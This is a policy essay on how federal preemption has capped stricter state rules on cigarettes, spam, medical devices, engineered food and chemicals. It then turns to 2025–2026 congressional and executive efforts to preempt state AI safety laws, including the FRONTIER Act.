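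In 2006, a judge in a federal lawsuit found that the leading cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades. Later court orders made them publish corrections in newspapers, on television and, from 2018, on leaflets attached to some packs. These corrections described the number of deaths from smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine far more bluntly than the official labels did, but they were temporary and took almost twenty years of litigation to obtain.

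### The 2009 Act and the missing pictures

In 1984, Congress replaced the label with four rotating messages, after the FTC had criticised the old one as overexposed, outdated and abstract. *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* lists the four messages. Unlike the old label, they name diseases, but none mentions addiction. They appear in small print on the side of the pack, and smokers often miss them, according to *Public attitudes toward larger cigarette pack warnings*, a national survey.

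The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 was a much larger step. It gave the FDA authority over tobacco products, reversing the result of the 2000 case. It also restored some of the power states had lost in 1969 by allowing them to restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content.

New York City required shops to display pictures of diseased organs beside cigarettes, but in 2012 a federal appeals court held that the federal labelling law still barred this. Providence, Rhode Island, banned discount coupons for cigarettes, and another appeals court upheld the ban in 2013. The 2009 Act preserved states' power to restrict sales, which Massachusetts used to ban menthol cigarettes. But it gave only the FDA the power to regulate how cigarettes are made, including their nicotine content. States could therefore go further than federal law on sales,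 but not on manufacturing.

Congress wrote nine new warnings for cigarette packs and ordered the FDA to add colour pictures of the effects of smoking. Each warning was to cover the top half of the front and back of the pack, but seventeen years later no American pack carries one.

The FDA issued its first picture warnings in 2011, but a federal appeals court rejected them the next year on free-speech grounds. The agency did not propose replacements until 2019. Its final rule, issued in 2020, had eleven warnings and kept only two of the nine Congress had written. The FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* lists all eleven, including some about less familiar dangers such as bladder cancer, blindness and diabetes. A Texas judge struck the rule down in 2022, again on free-speech grounds, but the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court covering Texas, reversed that decision in 2024.

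The companies then challenged the rule on other grounds. In August 2025 a Georgia judge threw it out because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the rulemaking. On 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a separate order postponing it. Judge Willett (2026) reasoned in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food and Drug Administration* that Congress had listed nine warnings and that the power to "adjust" their text did not include the power to add two more. The government's appeal in the Georgia case is still pending. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) predicts that packs will remain without pictures for the foreseeable future. The older text warnings probably remain in force.

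Most of this delay comes from free-speech law, the FDA's slowness and its rulemaking mistakes, and little comes from the 1965 Act. However, the latest ruling shows another way a law can limit its successor. In 2009, Congress specified the warnings so exactly that the FDA could not improve the list without a new law. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026), former FDA commissioner Robert Califf calls the difference between nine and eleven warnings trivial compared with the lives at stake.

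### What reduced smoking

The federal government's National Health Interview Survey gives these figures for adults who smoked cigarettes.

| Year | Share of adults | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | Congress requires the first label |
| 1970 | 37.4% | Broadcast ban becomes law |
| 1985 | 30.1% | Four rotating warnings appear |
| 1992 | 26.5% | *Cipollone* |
| 1998 | 24.1% | Master Settlement Agreement |
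| 2001 | 22.8% | *Reilly* |
| 2009 | 20.6% | Tobacco Control Act |
| 2022 | 11.6% | Graphic warnings still in court |

Smoking has fallen by more than 60% since 1985, but the official warning on cigarette packs has not changed in that time, so it is unlikely to have caused most of the decline.

Researchers have found it difficult to measure the effect of labels because a national government usually changes every pack at once, leaving no comparison group. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a 2012 systematic review, found too little evidence to estimate how much labels change smoking rates. One Australian study in the review reported that 11% of smokers quit after warnings grew from 15% to 25% of the pack, but it could not show how many would have quit anyway.

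Estimates of how much graphic warnings reduce smoking differ more than thirtyfold. In 2011 the FDA compared smoking trends in Canada, which already had graphic warnings, with those in the United States, and predicted that the warnings would lower the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points. In 2014 the economists Jidong Huang, Frank Chaloupka and Geoffrey Fong reanalysed the Canadian experience and estimated a fall of roughly 3 to 5 points. Because the two analyses disagree so much about the same country's warnings, neither is a secure basis for saying how many lives graphic warnings on American packs could have saved.

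The evidence for taxes is much stronger. States raise them at different times and by different amounts, so economists can compare the results. They have typically found that a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption by 3% to 5%, partly because some smokers cut down rather than quit. For smoke-free workplaces, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz combined 26 studies in 2002 and found that smoking prevalence was 3.8 percentage points lower in workplaces that banned smoking completely. Those workplaces may have had fewer committed smokers to begin with, so the effect of the bans is probably smaller than that.

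Nobody can reliably calculate from these figures how much each measure contributed, because the measures overlapped and people's attitudes to smoking were changing throughout. But the evidence for taxes and smoke-free laws, which the label law did not restrict, is stronger than the evidence for the label.

### Countries that could keep changing the pack

Canada began requiring warnings on packs in 1989. The industry challenged the law there too, and in 1995 the Canadian Supreme Court struck down important parts, including the warnings, for violating freedom of expression. Parliament passed a new law within two years. From December 2000, packs in Canada had to carry graphic warnings covering half of their main surfaces, and the government later raised this to three-quarters. Australia introduced graphic warnings in 2006 and in 2012 became the first country to ban brand logos and colours from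 packs. The American Cancer Society's *Advances in Tobacco Control* reports that more than 138 countries and territories require picture warnings.

These countries show that a stronger label can follow a weak first one. They do not prove that America's preemption clause caused the difference, since Congress could still order a stronger label itself. It did so in 2009, but challenges under free-speech and administrative law then stopped the label. The clause did prevent states such as California or Massachusetts from trying a stronger pack warning first, which could have put pressure on Congress to follow.

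The Canadian comparison also suggests that labels had a limited effect. About half of Canadians smoked in 1965 and about 11% in 2022, a decline only slightly steeper than the American one, even though Canadian packs carried much stronger warnings. High taxes and smoke-free laws spread in both countries.

*Effect of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Sanders-Jackson, Song and colleagues, 2013) examines warning labels across countries from 1965 to 2012. Countries adopted or changed about two labels a year until 1977 and about 22 a year after 2003. The Framework Convention, a World Health Organization treaty, sped this up. The study concludes that voluntary industry labels delayed mandatory ones, which would make a voluntary first step an upper limit on regulation. However, its estimates of the treaty's effect only weakly support that conclusion. For countries that started with voluntary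 labels, the estimate is so imprecise that the treaty could have had no effect or a larger effect than elsewhere.

### Ratchet for some controls, ceiling for others

Friedman reports in a History.com article that historians regard the 1965 label as an important first step that encouraged advertising limits and smoking bans. The broadcast ban is the best evidence for this view. The expiry date gave two agencies a chance to act, and the industry made concessions it had not offered before. The required health reports also contributed, but less, because the evidence against smoking was growing anyway.

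The law mainly set an upper limit on cigarette warnings, and snuff shows what states might have done without it. States could not require their own warnings on cigarettes, which killed far more people, but they could on smokeless tobacco because it had no federal label in the early 1980s. In July 1985, Massachusetts passed a law requiring a warning that snuff could be addictive and cause mouth cancer. By January 1986, 26 states had passed label laws, according to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, a history drawn from industry documents.

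The snuff industry responded as the cigarette industry had in 1965, by negotiating a federal warning law. Congress passed it in 1986, within a year of the state laws that prompted it. The federal law barred the states from requiring different warnings, even stronger ones. Its labels mentioned mouth cancer but left out addiction.

The label law did not block taxes or smoke-free laws, and it probably did little to bring them about. These measures are the main reason the legal limit on warnings did not become a limit on tobacco control as a whole. States could still use effective measures that Congress had not thought to forbid or did not want to forbid.

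A federal AI law with a narrow preemption clause could leave states in a similar position. If it barred them only from requiring a different safety framework, they could still require audits, restrict uses or sue companies that lied about their testing. A clause modelled on the 1969 wording, covering any state requirement "based on" catastrophic risk, would probably also stop states from requiring audits or setting conditions for release. Lawsuits over deception might still be allowed, but tobacco companies sold cigarettes under the federal label for more than thirty years before such lawsuits produced the 1998 settlement.

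## When federal law blocks stronger state law on spam, medical devices and food

Cigarette and snuff companies each accepted a federal warning law when stricter rules were on the way. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that other industries had done much the same. They traced the first major federal air pollution laws partly to carmakers and the soft coal industry, which faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. DeShazo and Freeman named this idea defensive preemption theory in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007) and applied it to climate policy.

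### Why an industry asks Congress for a law

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A state has adopted a rule that is expensive for an industry, or probably will.
2. Companies cannot cheaply limit their compliance to that state, or they expect other states to copy it.
3. They are more likely to get a mild rule from Congress than to defeat strict rules in one state after another.
4. Congress will not displace the state rules without putting some federal rule in their place.
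5. Companies will therefore support a mild federal rule that displaces the state rules, even if they would prefer to have no rule.

Suppose a federal rule that overrides state law would cost a company $2 million a year, and a strict state rule would cost it $6 million. While the state has only a 10% chance of passing its rule, the company's expected cost without a federal rule is $600,000 a year, so it opposes the federal rule. Once the state rule has passed, the federal rule would save the company $4 million a year, so the company lobbies for it even though its opinion of regulation hasn't changed.

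The third premise is the weakest, because supporters of regulation, like companies, turn to Congress. They want the whole country covered, so state laws seldom satisfy them. DeShazo and Freeman argued that state climate laws had brought both sides to Congress at once, and they expected federal climate legislation soon, including a system of tradable emissions permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009 but the Senate did not, which shows that demand from both sides can put a subject on Congress's agenda without producing a law.

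Industry is not behind every federal law that follows state laws. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, attributes federal environmental law to the older industrial states, which were already moving towards pollution control and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed states. That would explain federal floors better than ceilings. Dwyer, in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, adds that Congress rarely displaces state environmental law explicitly, because it needs the states' staff and technical knowledge to carry out its own programmes. Ceilings should therefore be more common where the federal government does not need the states' help, as with rules about labels or email.

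### Spam: an opt-in law that never took effect

About half of all email was spam in early 2003, by the filtering company Postini's count. *Spam*, a report for Congress (Smith, 2006), lists 38 states that passed anti-spam laws. California's SB 186, signed in September 2003, was one of the strictest. From 1 January 2004, its opt-in rule barred advertisers from emailing anyone in California who had not given them direct consent or already done business with them. Recipients could sue both the sender and the company whose product the message advertised.

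An email address rarely shows where its owner lives, so a marketer in another state could not easily avoid California's anti-spam law. ClickZ's *Marketers to Ask Feds to Quash California Anti-Spam Law* reports that NetCreations, a company that managed mailing lists, prepared for the law by beginning to remove every address that it could link to California or whose state it did not know.

Marketing associations asked Congress for a less restrictive federal law that would override state laws. Trevor Hughes, who led a coalition of email companies, complained that 37 states had spam laws, none of them consistent. According to Archie (2003), in *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1*, marketers lobbied aggressively to get the federal law passed before California's took effect. The Senate first passed its bill 97 to 0, less than a month after Davis signed SB 186, and the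 House passed an amended version 392 to 5. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, and it took effect on the day California's law would have.

FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributes the Act's strong industry support to preemption. But marketers also supported it because they feared that fraudulent messages were ruining email for honest advertisers. The Direct Marketing Association had given up on self-regulation for that reason in October 2002, almost a year before SB 186.

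The federal Act is an opt-out law. A company may email anyone until that person asks it to stop, and then has ten days to comply. It may not disguise who sent a message or use a deceptive subject line. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue violators, but recipients cannot. Debra Bowen, a California state senator, said that the Act legalizes spam rather than stopping it.

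Companies that intended to obey the federal spam law mostly did, but they sent little of the spam. In 2005 the FTC found that 89% of the online retailers it tested, all recognisable shops, stopped sending emails when asked. MX Logic, a company that sold email protection, counted messages from all senders and reported that 97% of unsolicited commercial email in 2004 broke the law.

Kigerl (2010), in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act*, compared trends in about 2.07 million spam messages from 1998 to 2008, before and after the Act took effect. The Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. Compliance with two of the three requirements Kigerl measured did not change, and compliance with the third fell. A later analysis of 5.5 million messages up to 2013, published by LSE (2015), also found no obvious break in the trend in 2004. It found signs that prosecutions, fines and detentions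 deterred some spammers, which suggests that enforcement mattered more than the passage of the Act.

It is unclear whether California's law would have worked better. Criminal spammers would presumably have ignored an opt-in rule too. The European Union's opt-in requirement took effect in October 2003, but spam crosses borders, and the security company Sophos estimated in April 2005 that 35.7% of it came from the United States. The people most likely to obey SB 186 were the honest marketers who lobbied against it, so Californians would probably have received less advertising from ordinary companies and about as much from fraudsters. But they certainly lost the right to sue over unwanted mail, and the rest of the country could not see whether such lawsuits would help.

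Congress had also asked the FTC to study stronger measures. In 2004 the FTC advised against a national do-not-email list because it thought spammers would use the list to find working addresses. In 2005 it advised against requiring a standard advertising label in subject lines. It also reviewed the Act that year and recommended no changes, though it asked for better powers to pursue spammers abroad, which Congress granted in 2006. More than twenty years after the Act passed, US law still lets businesses send commercial email until the recipient opts out.

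Federal preemption has hindered state efforts to regulate spam more strictly. When California legislators considered another email bill, AB 2546, the Email Senders & Providers Coalition and two other trade associations opposed it, arguing in part that federal law preempted it. Congress had let states keep laws against falsity and deception in commercial email, but the scope of this exception has been disputed ever since. Bronstad (2009), in *CAN-SPAM Preempts California Spam Law*, reports that a Los Angeles judge held that a California law on misleading email was preempted. In 2011, a California appeals court held that such laws were not preempted.

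Washington State has made the most of the exception. Its 1998 law lets people claim $500 for an email with a misleading subject line, without proving any harm. In 2025 the state's supreme court held that this covers any false fact in the subject line, such as a claim that a sale "ends tonight" when it doesn't. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State’s Commercial Electronic Mail Act* (2026) describes the many lawsuits that followed. Nike, one of the defendants, argued that CAN-SPAM preempted the law, but a federal judge disagreed in January 2026. As with cigarettes, states could use a law against deception to get around a federal limit, but only after many years.

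### Medical devices: a ceiling that depends on federal review

Before 1976 the FDA approved new drugs before sale but had no general power to do the same for medical devices. California began requiring approval for new devices in 1970. In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of women sued its manufacturer. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 more in response to this scandal than to create uniform rules for manufacturers.

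The Amendments sort devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must normally show the FDA reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, a process called premarket approval. A maker can usually avoid premarket approval by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. States may not impose any safety requirement "different from, or in addition to" a federal one that applies to the device, unless the FDA grants an exemption. This clause clearly displaced approval systems such as California's. It did not specify whether a jury's award of damages was also a state requirement, a question disputed mostly in court.

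Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after part of her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the part as equivalent to an older device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her lawsuit go ahead, by five votes to four on the most contested claims. It reasoned that the FDA had reviewed the part's similarity to an older one and had not set safety requirements for its design. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on a typical equivalence review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

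*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The device had been through premarket approval, and the Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred claims that it should have been designed or labelled differently. Patients could still sue if the manufacturer had broken the FDA's own rules. Justice Scalia argued that juries are badly placed to weigh a design's benefits against its risks, because they see the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had meant only to stop states from running rival approval systems. She found it hard to believe that Congress, in passing a law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, had removed their right to compensation without saying so.

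In 2009, a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss lawsuits by patients with the Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic had stopped selling the wire in 2007 because it could fracture. The company settled for $268 million in 2010 while appeals continued, so some patients still received compensation. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2008 and 2009 to reverse *Riegel*, but the device industry opposed them and neither chamber held a vote.

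Nobody has measured convincingly whether this made devices more or less safe. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, argues that lawsuits uncover safety information that manufacturers have kept secret and regulators later use. It cites car fuel tanks, where it says lawsuits protected people after federal regulators had largely neglected the problem. If lawsuits also uncover such information about devices, *Riegel* removed one way of learning about the most dangerous ones, though the FDA examines those most thoroughly.

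Together, the two rulings limit state law roughly in proportion to federal scrutiny. Manufacturers get broad protection from lawsuits over devices that went through the long review, and much less over devices that went through the short one. Federal regulation also continued to grow. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths caused by devices, and in 2022 it required manufacturers of internet-connected devices to plan for cyberattacks. Every five years since 2002, Congress has had to renew the fees that pay for device reviews, which gives it a regular occasion to change the law.

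### Genetically engineered food: a weaker label for more people

In May 2014, Vermont became the first state to enact a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food without waiting for other states to join. From July 2016, most packaged food with such ingredients had to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering". Fighting these proposals one state at a time had already been expensive for the industry, which spent about $46 million to defeat a ballot measure in California in 2012 and about $22 million to defeat another in Washington State the next year.

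The Grocery Manufacturers Association first sought a federal law that would bar states from requiring labels and leave labelling voluntary. The House passed one in 2015, but a similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016. With Vermont's deadline approaching, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because labelling them for only one state would be too costly. The association then supported a compromise that made disclosure mandatory. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

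This sequence is unusually good evidence for the fourth premise, that Congress will not displace state rules without imposing a federal duty. The industry asked for preemption without such a duty and could not get it, even though it had majority support in the House.

The compromise let companies choose between words, a symbol and a scannable digital link. It immediately barred states from requiring different labels, but the Department of Agriculture did not make federal disclosure compulsory until January 2022. As a result, no government in the United States required a label for more than five years. The department also chose the less familiar word "bioengineered", and exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar from engineered beets, if tests could no longer detect the modified genetic material. It cannot fine companies that fail to disclose.

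Federal disclosure applies nationwide, while Vermont has about 0.2% of the country's population. Whether the federal law was progress for supporters of labelling depends on what companies would have done without it. If they had kept printing Vermont's wording on packages nationwide, as General Mills had begun to do, the federal law weakened a label that most Americans were about to see. If they had instead made special packages for Vermont or stopped selling some products there, the federal law gave other Americans information they would not have had.

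The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the state's labels appeared, and found that opposition to genetically engineered food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. This is evidence against manufacturers' warnings that a label would frighten shoppers, though the surveys recorded what people said, not what they bought. Federal preemption ended Vermont's labeling requirement soon after it began to produce results.

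The federal label was still in dispute nine years after Congress displaced Vermont's. In 2017, a study ordered by Congress found that 85% of participating shoppers had technical trouble with digital links. The department responded by letting companies offer disclosure by text message instead. Natural Grocers, a supermarket chain, and several advocacy groups sued, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that the text-message option did not meet the law's requirements but left the rule in force while the department reconsidered it. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the department was also wrong to exempt refined foods merely because tests could not detect modified material.

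### Chemicals: wider preemption with stronger federal powers

The 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act took power from the states but was not a weak law. Such laws should usually be weak if industries seek preemption to avoid strict rules. The original 1976 Act left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a safety review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it had chosen the "least burdensome" adequate rule. The agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because it failed this test. The EPA hardly tried to restrict existing chemicals under the Act for the next two decades.

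States filled some of the gap, for instance by banning the chemical BPA from baby bottles and certain flame retardants from furniture. As the theory predicts, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, came to support a federal reform that would limit such state laws, but it could not get a weak reform. The House passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote.

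The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to judge whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost. It set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and required the EPA to make a finding about a new chemical's risk before a company can sell it. Previously, a company could sell a new chemical if the EPA did not object within a set period.

States lose power over a chemical in two stages. While the EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical, states generally may not adopt new restrictions on it, although Congress exempted the first ten chemicals from this pause. Once the EPA has restricted a chemical or found that it poses no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict it for the uses and risks the EPA considered. State restrictions from before April 2016 remain in effect, and states can still require companies to report information about their chemicals.

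The EPA completed most of its first ten evaluations late. Such delays matter under this law because the pause can block a state from acting for years before any federal protection exists. Still, in March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported into the country, 35 years after its first attempt. The old law had prevented that ban, so the reform raised the federal standard even though it further restricted what states could do.

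The chemical industry wanted relief from state laws, but it also hoped that a credible federal review would reassure customers who no longer trusted the EPA to check chemicals. That hope may explain why it accepted so much. That motive was probably weaker for email marketers, because their customers could judge spam for themselves.

### Uniform rules and lost corrections

In Senate testimony favouring preemption, Untereiner (2007) pointed out that the United States has 50 states and more than 87,500 local governments, whose conflicting rules can burden trade. A food company that supplies many states from one warehouse may have to separate its stock if the states require different labels. Consumers pay part of that cost, including those in states that don't require the label.

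Critics of preemption accept that it is sometimes justified. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* says this is usually where states demand physically incompatible products or where different rules destroy economies of scale. The second condition plausibly applied to food packaging, but less clearly to email, because a marketer who got consent from everyone would have satisfied both the opt-in and the opt-out states. Such a marketer would have been objecting mostly to how strict California's rule was. Uniformity is a reason to have one federal rule, but a federal opt-in rule would have been just as uniform as the one Congress passed.

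The case against ceilings is that they remove other chances to correct a bad rule. Buzbee counts lawsuits among those chances, because they involve different people than a regulator's review does and obtain evidence in different ways. An injured patient, for example, has a reason to look for a defect that a federal agency missed. This argument is strongest when the regulator knows much less than the companies it regulates. It is weaker when juries in different states reach opposite conclusions about the same design, since a manufacturer cannot follow all of them.

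Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that state laws can force Congress to deal with controversial subjects it tends to avoid, because the affected businesses will ask Congress for relief. Hills therefore wants courts not to infer preemption when Congress has not clearly stated it. Businesses would then have to ask for it openly, which would give a fairer chance to their opponents, who rely more on publicity than on influence within Congress.

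On this view, a state law can be useful even if Congress later displaces it. Vermont's law was in force for four weeks but led to mandatory disclosure in every state. However, Hills's rule for courts cannot stop Congress from writing an explicit ceiling, as it did in all four cases here. The debate he hopes for also does not always happen. The spam bill passed almost unanimously within three months of the state law that prompted it.

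### When a federal standard freezes

| Federal law | When states lose power | Federal rules since then |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM (2003) | When the Act takes effect | More detail on opting out, but still no opt-in |
| Medical Device Amendments (1976) | When a federal requirement applies to a device | Hospital reporting in 1990, cybersecurity in 2022 |
| Bioengineered food disclosure (2016) | At once, over five years before disclosure is compulsory | Dispute over coverage and digital links |
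| Chemicals reform (2016) | In stages, as the EPA reviews each chemical | Restrictions on individual chemicals, including asbestos |

The federal rules on spam and food changed least, and they are the two that displaced state law without waiting for a regulator to examine anything. Email marketers and food companies had nearly everything they wanted from Congress within weeks of the President's signature, so they had little reason to support further federal action. A chemical company that wants protection from new state restrictions after the pause ends needs the EPA to reach a decision, so it has an interest in a working agency, although it will prefer a lenient decision.

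A standard also tends to stay the same when nobody has to decide whether to change it. The FTC had to report on a do-not-email list and had the power to create one, but companies kept their protection from state law whether or not it created the list. Cigarette makers were in a weaker position in 1969 because their protection from advertising rules was about to expire.

How much a frozen standard matters depends on the exceptions in the preemption clause and on changes in technology. Washington's law on subject lines shows that a state can still put pressure on companies if the clause has an exception for deception. The FTC found in 2005 that less spam was reaching people's inboxes because filters had improved, which made a better law less necessary. A frozen rule does more harm where the danger is growing and no private substitute exists.

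Four laws are too few to separate these causes. Devices and chemicals both have large expert agencies that review individual products, which may explain the changes in their rules better than the timing of preemption does. But the incentive is easy to see in all four cases. If Congress barred state AI safety rules when it passed a federal transparency law, developers would have little reason to help it pass a second one.

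## The attempts to preempt state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. Their early proposals would have taken power from the states without giving AI developers any safety duties. Starting in June 2026, members of both parties proposed federal safety duties that borrow heavily from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

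### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to develop or use. The moratorium would therefore have blocked states from enforcing rules on hiring software as well as rules on frontier models.

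The moratorium would not have replaced state safety duties for developers with federal ones. The Senate's version tied it to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. Negotiators then shortened it to five years, but their compromise failed when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had helped write it, withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

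Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Once the compromise had failed, senators who favoured preemption had little to gain from voting to keep a provision that was certain to be removed. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove it.

### From a defence bill to an executive order

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again circulated language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the idea in early December for lack of support.

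President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.

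A president cannot preempt state law by announcing a policy. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and Congress has not passed one on frontier AI safety. The order's immediate effect on a law like SB 53 was therefore mostly a threat of litigation and lost funding, and it gave developers no new safety duties.

The order also called for recommendations to Congress on a single national framework. The White House released them in March 2026 as a template for legislation, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The template could not take power from the states or place duties on developers until Congress acted. Blackburn wrote her own bill with strict safeguards for children. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, preferred to enact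 the framework through several bills, with child protection in a separate one.

### The June draft: a three-year bar and outside audits

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would still allow state laws that apply to every business, lawsuits under common law, and state rules on how companies deploy and use AI.

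Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed state provisions the draft would have preempted, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of a California law on watermarking. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

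Development is also hard to separate from use. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive preemption. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that courts might treat such a law as a regulation of development if it made a company retrain its model before release.

The federal duties resembled those in SB 53. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and all covered developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days. The draft counted loss of control over a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered more cases like the OpenAI hack that SB 53 missed.

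The draft also went further than SB 53 by requiring audits. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to check whether it was obeying the law and whether its precautions were good enough. Precautions would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Judging this is much harder than checking whether a company has followed its own framework, because the auditor must estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened.

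Both the bar on state laws and the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would then have wanted Congress to extend the bar, and safety groups would have wanted it to extend the audits. If Congress had failed to agree, states would have regained their power, but the federal audits would have ended. The 1969 expiry date in the cigarette law put similar pressure on Congress to revisit the subject.

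### The FRONTIER Act: narrower preemption without an end date

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from placing obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The ban would have no expiry date, but states could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

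The clause forbids states to adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new" substantive obligations, and a state might read the word "new" as exempting laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests otherwise, because it names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

The FRONTIER Act would bar California from requiring independent verification or wider incident reporting, two of the measures in Newsom's September order. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their models might survive because it requires no disclosure, audit or report, but a court could still find that it obstructs the federal scheme.

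The preemption clause also covers more models than the federal duties do. It blocks state catastrophic-risk rules for any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trained a specialised biology model with a tenth of that computing power would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules. Even if the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, no state could require the company to disclose its safety testing or hire an auditor.

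The bill's new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in several ways for the developers it covers. It sorts these developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

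| Developer | Threshold over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and obey a safety framework; pass an independent compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to assess whether precautions are adequate |

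The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, whereas SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds and precautions. The maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million a day.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a 90-day final order, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

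The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would give the federal government a strong power, but it would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also criticizes the exchange because the preemption clause does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the transparency rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, states would still be unable to pass their own. According to the commentary, adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

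Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits, but the preemption clause has no such delay. There might therefore be up to a year in which neither the states nor the federal government could enforce a framework requirement. Congress left a similar but longer gap when it preempted Vermont's food labeling law.

The new bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive, since it falls outside the three areas closed to states, but whistleblowers in states without such a law would get no protection from the FRONTIER Act.

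The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

### A Senate deal and a revised House bill

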